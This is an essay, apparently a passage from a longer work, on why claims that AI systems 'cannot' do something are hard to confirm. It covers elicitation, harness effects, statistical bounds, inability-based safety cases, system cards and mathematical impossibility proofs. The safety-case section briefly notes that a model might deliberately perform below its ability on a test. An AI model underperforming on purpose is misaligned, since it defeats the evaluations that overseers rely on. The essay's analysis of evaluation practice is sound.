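This is also a universal claim, but about setups instead of machines, so it can be refuted but never confirmed. Testers call the work of finding a good setup "elicitation."

Further training is the most awkward part of a setup because it changes the model, and enough of it can produce what is practically a different model. Claiming that "this model cannot do X" even with unlimited training is therefore close to making a claim about every model of the same size and design. A claim that excludes further training may be true, but it does little to reassure anyone worried that a thief will copy the model and retrain it.

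The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. The writer Gwern Branwen (2020) adapted this for users of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model produce answers, usually with some randomness. Branwen added that when GPT-3 failed at a task, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked.

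In both remarks, tests can show that something is present but not that it is absent. Dijkstra is concerned with faults in a program, which one failure reveals and no number of successes can rule out. Gwern applies the same logic to a model's abilities, so the conclusive result is a success, and repeated failures don't show that the model lacks the ability.

### GPT-3's nonsense and Lampinen's nested sentences

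In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 questions no normal person would ask. It answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object that a question was nonsense.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the model was only continuing the conversation as the AI in it might, so the prompt had to describe what that AI could do. He added an opening explaining that the AI answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and he gave two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a test of a longer version of this prompt, in which GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed only the question of how to calculate the volume of a square, which people get wrong too. It also accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and most of the seven it rejected were ones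 nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on a certain day.

GPT-3 could flag nonsense, but it is less clear how well. It wrongly flagged a question about how hard drives work, apparently because both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense, and it stopped doing so when the prompt included two sensible ones. Davis (2022), the computer scientist who later devised a task for Marcus and Brundage's bet, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He tried a similar prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 labelled a question nonsense when it asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is odd but meaningful. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anybody in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that it did better than chance on his small sample but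 was not reliable. The new prompt therefore refuted the claim that GPT-3 cannot recognise nonsense, but not the claim that it cannot do so reliably.

A second case involves nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cars wants are rusty", where each verb has to agree with the right noun. Earlier research had found that language models handled the hardest of these sentences worse than people did. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the bare sentences. He gave large models a short prompt with some examples, much less help than the people had received, and the models then did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The original comparison was therefore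 poor evidence of what the models couldn't do.

It is sometimes debatable whether a new setup still tests the same task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models fail on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Moving *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which models wrote a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy. This refutes the claim that the models could not work out how to solve the puzzle, but not the claim that they could not write out 32,767 moves without a mistake, because they wrote a program instead.

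### What the software threw away

Newer models depend less on how a prompt is worded, but they work through long tasks inside software, often called a harness, that controls what input they receive at each step. The harness can cause failures that look like the model's own.

In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI asked why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised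 old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. But The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for the test and every customer could use them, though he saw a problem in comparing companies that use different settings. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now publishes both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort with the standard harness and 98 per cent at the same effort with the harness that uses OpenAI's own features.

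*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) isolated the cause with a controlled experiment. OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna worked through a series of routine steps, saw a fact along the way, and later had to pick that fact from ten options. With the full record in view, it succeeded in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the oldest steps, including the one that contained the fact, the model succeeded in 15 of 200 (7.5 per cent), about what guessing would achieve. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200.

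Once the harness had deleted the fact, no system could have done better than guess, so the model was not at fault. But a tester who saw only the scores, and did not know about the deletion, could plausibly have blamed the 185 failures on poor memory.

Lencevicius also broke down the gap between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four games, the gap was 63 points. Summarising old moves instead of dropping them closed 43 per cent of it, and adding a sentence to the prompt that invited the model to carry notes forward raised this to 86 per cent. The sentence added about 27 points, but this figure is rough because each game was run only once.

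### Three hundred failures

Suppose a tester fixes the setup and makes 300 independent tries at X, all of which fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 per cent, and with any higher rate it would be smaller still. So the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate in this setup is below about 1 per cent. "95 per cent confidence" describes the method: whatever the true rate is, a bound calculated in this way will be too low at most one time in twenty. Somebody who starts from Laplace's uniform prior gets almost the same number as a probability. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the bound after *n* failures at about 3/*n*.

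| True success rate | Probability that 300 tries all fail | Successes to expect in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on who will use the model. About three times out of four, this test would miss an ability that appears once in a thousand tries, but that ability would appear about a thousand times in a million tries by the public. The tester would need about 3,000 failures to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

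A bigger problem is that the bound covers only the setup tested. Lencevicius repeated the memory experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. With the truncated record, the model did not guess the missing fact and so scored 0 out of 200. By the rule of three, its success rate in that setup was below 1.5 per cent. That bound was correct, but the same model scored 200 out of 200 with the full record. Another ten thousand tries with the truncated record would have tightened the bound without revealing that the model could succeed with the full one.

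Trying 300 different prompts is better than trying one prompt 300 times. But the calculation then applies only to prompts chosen the same way, and the prompt that works may be one these testers would never have written.

### How to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A mistaken "cannot" is usually just embarrassing, but it matters much more when a company releases a model because it believes the model cannot help anyone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear energy write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early AI safety cases would mostly rely on inability, the argument that a system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing.

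*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks, using "inability" to mean that the system could not do X even with its safeguards removed. The argument starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly and replaces it with narrower claims, making an assumption at each step, until it reaches a claim about test scores.

| Step | Example | Assumption |
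|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| Risk models | It does not help a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | The listed scenarios include the easiest ways to do serious harm |
| Proxy tasks | It does badly at contests in which players break into practice systems | Anything able to help in a real attack would do well in these contests |
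| Evaluation | It scores no higher than an apprentice in cybersecurity | The test conditions bring out what an attacker could bring out |

The last row is a finite claim that testers can verify. The universal claim about setups is now an assumption. If the evaluation used a poor harness, the conclusion may be false even though the scores are accurate.

The assumption about proxy tasks explains why easy tests are useful. If a real attack requires a simple skill that the model lacks, the model can't carry out the attack, however good it is at everything else. A model that passes an easy test has the skill but may still be harmless. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and the company has to use harder ones that cost more and are more difficult to interpret.

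Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody can list every scenario. For new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case if they discover a problem. They also collect "defeaters", or ways the evidence could fail to support a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of defeaters for the same kind of argument. One is circularity, where testers design an evaluation assuming that AI systems lack the ability being tested. For instance, they might not let a model run its code because they don't expect the code to work. A model might also perform below its ability on a test, which the score alone would not reveal.

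### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds and requires stricter protections for a model that reaches one. The policy also requires them if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that the model lacks the capability.

The relevant threshold in May 2025 was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical education. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside experts found its performance qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established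 that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with defences against misuse and theft, which it said it might remove if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It did rule out the need for the next, even stricter level of protection, and it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had not come near the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an interview for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, "but we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

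This was a sensible way to treat an open claim, because one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Needless protections on a harmless model cost money and block some legitimate requests, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected could lead to deaths. Suppose the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the drawbacks of the protections, and the protections would prevent it. Then a company should apply them unless the probability of the harm is below one in a thousand, so believing that the model probably can't cause the harm is not enough reason to leave them out.

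### System cards in 2026

AI companies publish their test results in documents called system cards. In 2026 Anthropic's cards still contained inability claims about its strongest models, but the company was less sure of some of them. In June it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Anthropic (2026) treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, roughly the ability it had been unable to rule out a year earlier. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns new weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models.

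In September the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, this time on whether the model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that the assessment depended on tests that people have to run, and found no new automated test for this threshold since May. One would expect this once models pass the easy proxies. Because experts are expensive, evaluators will make fewer attempts and try fewer setups, so they will be less likely to detect the capability just when the model is close to the threshold.

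Other claims leave a wider margin for error. In July the company judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and was "not close" to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers. It based its case for the model's safety partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

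A risk estimate can also rise without anyone demonstrating a new ability. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### When it is reasonable to act on "cannot"

A company can act on an inability claim without verifying it, and it could never release anything if it waited for verification. It can try harder to draw out the dangerous ability than likely attackers would. Its testers can remove the safeguards, train the model on the dangerous task, give it good tools, let it run for a long time and pay experts to help. If the model still falls far short, an attacker with fewer resources would have to find a bigger improvement than any the testers found. The gap between the model's best performance and the dangerous level is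 the safety margin, which Anthropic asks for with the phrase "sufficiently far below."

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are compatible with this reply, because a margin only has to cover the gains that remain after testers have used every method they know. These should usually be much smaller than the jump from 17.5 to 98 per cent, which no ordinary margin would cover. The better settings behind that jump were already in OpenAI's products, and testers who wanted to know the most that the model could do would have turned them on. The standard harness did not use them because it is kept plain so that companies can compete on equal terms.

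It is also harder to measure, because it depends on methods that nobody has thought of yet. One way to estimate it is to apply today's best methods to a model from two years ago and see how far the model exceeds the scores in its original assessment. A modest margin is enough if old models gain little, but the margins in use now are probably too small if some gain a great deal.

How long the margin has to last depends on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it whenever someone finds a better method, and can add protections or withdraw it. It therefore needs to claim only that nobody will get the model to do X before the next test. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively withdraw a model once anyone can download and copy it. The margin for such a model has to cover every prompt, tool and training method that people invent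 for as long as copies exist.

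## Impossibility claims backed by proof

Mathematical proof is the main exception to the rule that impossibility claims can't be confirmed, because a proof can cover every member of a class by reasoning from what they all have in common. But a theorem applies only to mathematically defined machines and tasks. Extending it to real ones requires a bridge premise, which is the assumption that they match the definitions closely enough for the theorem to apply.

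If the proof is correct, the theorem is certain, but the bridge premise is an ordinary claim about the world and can be false. When a machine does something that people thought a theorem had ruled out, the theorem still holds and the bridge premise was wrong.

### A threshold unit and exclusive-or

A threshold unit is a very simple model of a nerve cell. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many such units.

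The task is exclusive-or, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A unit that does this has to meet four conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is greater than zero, 2*t* is greater than *t*, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than *t*. But the last row requires the sum to be less than *t*. No numbers meet all four conditions, so no threshold unit can compute exclusive-or, whatever the training method.

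Three units in two layers can compute exclusive or (XOR). Units A and B each receive both inputs, with weights of 1. A has a threshold of 1, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. B has a threshold of 2, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The third unit subtracts B's output from A's and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1, which happens when exactly one input is 1.

People often credit the proof about the single unit to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), but the book's theorems go further. Minsky and Papert studied machines in which many detectors, each connected to some of the points on a grid, feed a single threshold unit that weighs their outputs. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point. Exclusive-or is the case with two points. They also proved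 that, with any fixed limit on the number of points per detector, such machines cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece once the grid is large enough.

Many readers concluded that neural networks were a dead end. The theorems did not show this, since they covered only machines with one layer of adjustable weights, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. Minsky and Papert lacked a good way to train networks with more layers. They wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgement and invited others to test it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published results showing that a network with an extra layer could learn exclusive-or when trained with backpropagation. Minsky and Papert's judgement turned out to be wrong, although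 all the theorems in their book are still true.

### The halting theorem

The halting theorem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936, covers a far larger class, every program for every digital computer. According to the theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose a program, H, could always determine whether any given program stops on a given input. Then we could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D runs for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

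The bridge premise here is the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. It is still among the best-supported bridge premises, because the very different definitions that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s all turned out to be equivalent.

It is easier to be wrong about which task the theorem rules out. It rules out a program that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people write. It also doesn't rule out a checker for computers with a fixed amount of memory. Without further input, such a computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A bigger computer could in principle watch for either outcome, but if the computer being checked had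 10^50,000 possible states, as Turing's Manchester machine did, this might take a very long time.

### Turing's reply and Penrose's argument

By 1950 people were using such theorems to argue that machines could not think, an argument Turing called the mathematical objection. Any machine that answers questions will answer some wrongly or not at all, and the objectors held that the human mind has no such limit.

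Turing accepted the theorem but pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, so he thought they had little reason to be pleased when a machine did. And someone who finds a question that defeats one machine has beaten only that machine, since another may answer it correctly. The theorem establishes that every machine fails on some question, but that question can differ from machine to machine. No single halting question defeats every machine, because the correct answer is either yes or no, and a trivial program can print it.

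The physicist Roger Penrose developed the objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's ability to recognise truths is equivalent to some set of rules, F.
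2. If F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that F is sound, and therefore that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can recognise a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how ideas about computing have risen and fallen, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find mathematical truth.

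The usual answer is that the third step has no support. Anyone can see that *if* F is consistent then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A complete set of rules for a mathematician's thinking would presumably be enormous, and there is no reason to expect that the mathematician could check that it is consistent. Mathematicians have also been wrong about much shorter sets of rules. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. So mathematicians may be following unsound rules, or sound rules whose soundness they cannot establish, and Penrose's word "knowably" allows both possibilities.

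*Paradigms for computation* also describes a cruder, invalid inference that many intelligent people drew from Gödel, that computers cannot do mathematics because mathematics cannot be fully automated. Incompleteness rules out a machine that proves every truth of arithmetic, but a machine that cannot do that could still prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Five cups and a transformer

Current language models are transformers, networks that produce each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole input at once, so a longer input means more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

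William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a circuit of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, and that the number of units it needs grows only moderately with the input's length. The theorem assumes the number of digits in the transformer's internal calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

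Five cups sit in a row and are swapped two at a time, and the task is to track where each one ends up. In the 1980s, David Barrington showed that if threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers could do this for any number of swaps, they could also do a whole class of other tasks that most complexity theorists believe they can't. If that belief is right, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass. The circuits can track four cups, because the possible rearrangements of four objects have a simpler structure.

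A transformer can play this game as a person would, by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. It reads what it has written back as input, so each swap gets its own pass, which needs only the last recorded order and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve any task that, like this one, needs only a fixed amount of memory, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve every problem that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows the same way. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) saw the same difference in experiments. Small transformers trained on tasks that included combining rearrangements of five objects did much better when they wrote out the steps.

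An argument from the single-pass theorem that language models cannot track the cups needs the bridge premise that models answer in a single pass. That fairly described how many people used them in 2020, but it is false of today's reasoning models. The theorem also sets no limit at any particular length. A large enough transformer could handle every sequence of up to a thousand swaps in one pass, so engineers cannot use the theorem alone to find where a given model will start to fail.

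### Dr. Ingenia's problem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) announced a far more ambitious result, a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A task is intractable if the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could finish any but small cases. Whereas the halting theorem rules something out even in principle, van Rooij and colleagues accept that a computer could in principle think like a person, but argue that engineers cannot get there by having machines learn from data.

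They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

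Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(*n*) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She also doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that the real one would be at least as hard.

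The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable under standard assumptions.

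Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. Anybody could then repeatedly feed it the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, they would answer that a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise that none does. Her method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so she cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human only until somebody tests it rigorously.

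### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a critique published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol 𝒟 in two ways. When they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. The step from her method to the puzzle works only if the method can learn from all such distributions, whereas an engineer who wants to imitate people needs a method that works on just the distribution of human behaviour.

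Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, tests the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. Every step works as before, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label these pictures, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The same reasoning would show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

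According to Guerzhoy, the proof establishes that for any learning method there is some distribution from which it cannot feasibly learn. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour may not be such a distribution, because it has a lot of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A learning method that suits this structure could succeed on human behaviour even if it fails on the puzzle.

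Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a fast process can generate, a restriction that follows if human thinking is fast computation. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little, since a fast process can also generate strings that no person would produce. The 2024 paper also suggests an answer to the ImageNet example by distinguishing narrow tasks with a fixed set of problems, such as chess, from capacities such as language and reasoning, which people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. But the proof does not use this distinction, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as having "no special connection to human cognition".

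Guerzhoy's objection seems to me to refute the proof but not its conclusion, and he does not claim to have shown that machines can learn to think like people. He considers a possible repair to the argument. People can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. If human behaviour includes enough of these, perhaps some of it is unlearnable. But people do such calculations with pen and paper, and a learner that also sees the working has a much easier task, as the transformer with its cups does. A repaired proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has supplied.

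### Five kinds of sceptical argument

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve.

| Kind of limit | What the sceptic claims about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No Turing machine can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel |
| Complexity | A machine could produce it, but not in a feasible time | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out which of one's many beliefs a new fact affects |
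| Learnability | A fast enough program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues |
| Representation | No setting of a language model's weights would produce it | The comparison of language models with programs that only count which words follow which |
| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation at all | The argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning |

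Sorting an argument this way shows what a proof of it would have to establish. The exclusive-or theorem is about representation, because it covers every possible setting of the weights. The wider lesson readers took from Minsky and Papert was about the feasibility of larger networks, and needed a different proof that nobody had. Guerzhoy also separates claims that a task is beyond machines from claims that it may be, since only the first kind requires a proof. Many arguments that seem to be about representation are actually about learnability, because large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions.

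Most of these arguments have no proof, and one has already failed a test. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller observed that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no pure language model, meaning one that learns only from text, could solve the problem. GPT-3, a model of this kind, could do simple sums the same year.

Even a proof may start from an unproved assumption. Guerzhoy points out that arguments about complexity and learnability usually depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP or on a stronger one. Such a proof shows only that the task is infeasible if the assumption is true. If someone refuted the assumption, the proof would still be valid but would no longer be a reason to believe that the task is infeasible.

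Guerzhoy thinks the assumption may beg the question. Evolution is a physical process that produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something almost infinitely unlikely happened on earth. This argument works well against anyone who thinks no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not involve learning from samples of human behaviour, and it had billions of years.

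### Landgrebe and Smith's missing proof

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest claim of mathematical impossibility. They argue that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being. Their formal argument, restated in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, relies on non-ergodic processes, in which averages over many cases need not match what happens to a single case over time.

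They illustrate the idea with a gamble. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Nearly everyone goes broke, but the average still grows because a few players become immensely rich.

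The mathematical guarantees of machine learning hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from new distributions, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later. This is correct, but the absence of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. People face the same changing world without any guarantee and mostly cope. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence is this ability to cope without preparation and that mathematics cannot capture it, but they needed to prove the second claim and here they assume it.

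The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport had already made a similar complaint about Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He separates two things they might mean when they say that nobody can model complex systems mathematically. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no currently known method will do it, while the "Logical Cannot" means that there could not be any other method. Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot, and they cite the halting theorem as an example of this kind of impossibility. But that theorem is proved by deriving a contradiction, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. They support their claim that no new mathematics will help by appealing to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport notes that people could have ruled out the calculus in the same way before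 Newton and Leibniz.

Rapaport also doubts that an intelligent machine needs the kind of model Landgrebe and Smith demand. Human drivers have no exact model of traffic, and a self-driving car would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for perfection, and that mathematics cannot model even a parrot's way of dealing with a new situation. But their later essay seems to concede Rapaport's main point. They say there that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable given the right equations and starting conditions, only that nobody can obtain these. This prediction about what mathematicians and learning programs will ever find is itself an impossibility claim without a proof.

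Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument when they criticise their opponents' use of a theorem. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Some enthusiasts infer that a big enough network could be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and that the inference assumes intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. A proof of possibility therefore needs a bridge premise, just as a proof of impossibility does.

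### Limits from physics

Landgrebe and Smith compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport rejects the comparison, because a perpetual motion machine would contradict established laws of physics, and nobody has shown that an intelligent machine would contradict any.

An impossibility that follows from a physical law falls between a theorem and a record of failures. Take the claim that no machine in London can learn the result of a coin toss in Sydney within 30 milliseconds of the coin landing. The straight line through the earth between the two cities is about 12,400 kilometres long, and light would need about 41 milliseconds to cover it. If no signal travels faster than light, the claim follows, whatever the machine is made of and however intelligent it is.

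This argument also needs a bridge premise, and it can fail if it is worded carelessly. A camera in Sydney could film the coin in the air, and a computer there could predict how it will land and send the answer to London before it lands. The London machine would then have the right result in time without breaking any physical law. To rule this out, the claimant has to choose an event that nobody can predict, such as the decay of a particular radioactive atom.

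No experiment can verify the law, but more than a century of tests of relativity, on particles, clocks and starlight, strongly support it. Many of those tests would probably have failed if the theory were badly wrong. A report of a faster-than-light signal is therefore much more likely to be an error than a refutation. In September 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. Most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, and within months the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

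## Counting claims as refuted, held or still open

People who keep count of claims that machines would never do something usually sort them into claims that failed and claims that held. Most of the claims counted as held should be counted as still open. A claim can be shown to have held only if someone proves it or if it sets a deadline that passes without a machine doing the task. For any other claim, the most anyone can say is that no machine has refuted it yet.

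Suppose a sceptic said in 1990 that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion, beat one of the best go players, solve an open Erdős problem or prove the Riemann hypothesis. Machines have since done all four, most recently in November 2026, when Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis under Levent Alpöge's guidance. The sceptic's record therefore depends on when somebody counts:

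| Count at the end of | Still standing | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4 | 0 |
| 2000 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 0 | 4 |

The score fell from four out of four to zero, though the sceptic made no new claims. On a fixed list, claims move from standing to refuted and don't move back, unless someone has to withdraw a refutation, as Barreto did with Problem 333. Apart from such withdrawals, the number of claims still standing can only fall or stay the same at each later count. The final zero is not evidence about impossibility claims in general, since these four were included because machines had refuted them. Adding new claims improves the score for a while because every claim starts out unrefuted, so a sceptic who published new ones every year would always have some still standing.

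Optimists' undated promises move in the opposite direction, from open to verified. But most of the failed promises cited against optimists had dates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recalls experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible, then notes that a similar list can be made of optimistic forecasts that failed, such as the self-driving cars promised in 1958 and again in 2016. A missed deadline, unlike a refuted "never", leaves open whether the thing will ever happen, so the relative lengths of the two lists are very weak evidence of which side has better judgement.

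### Five codes instead of two

A usable record needs five codes:

| Code | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
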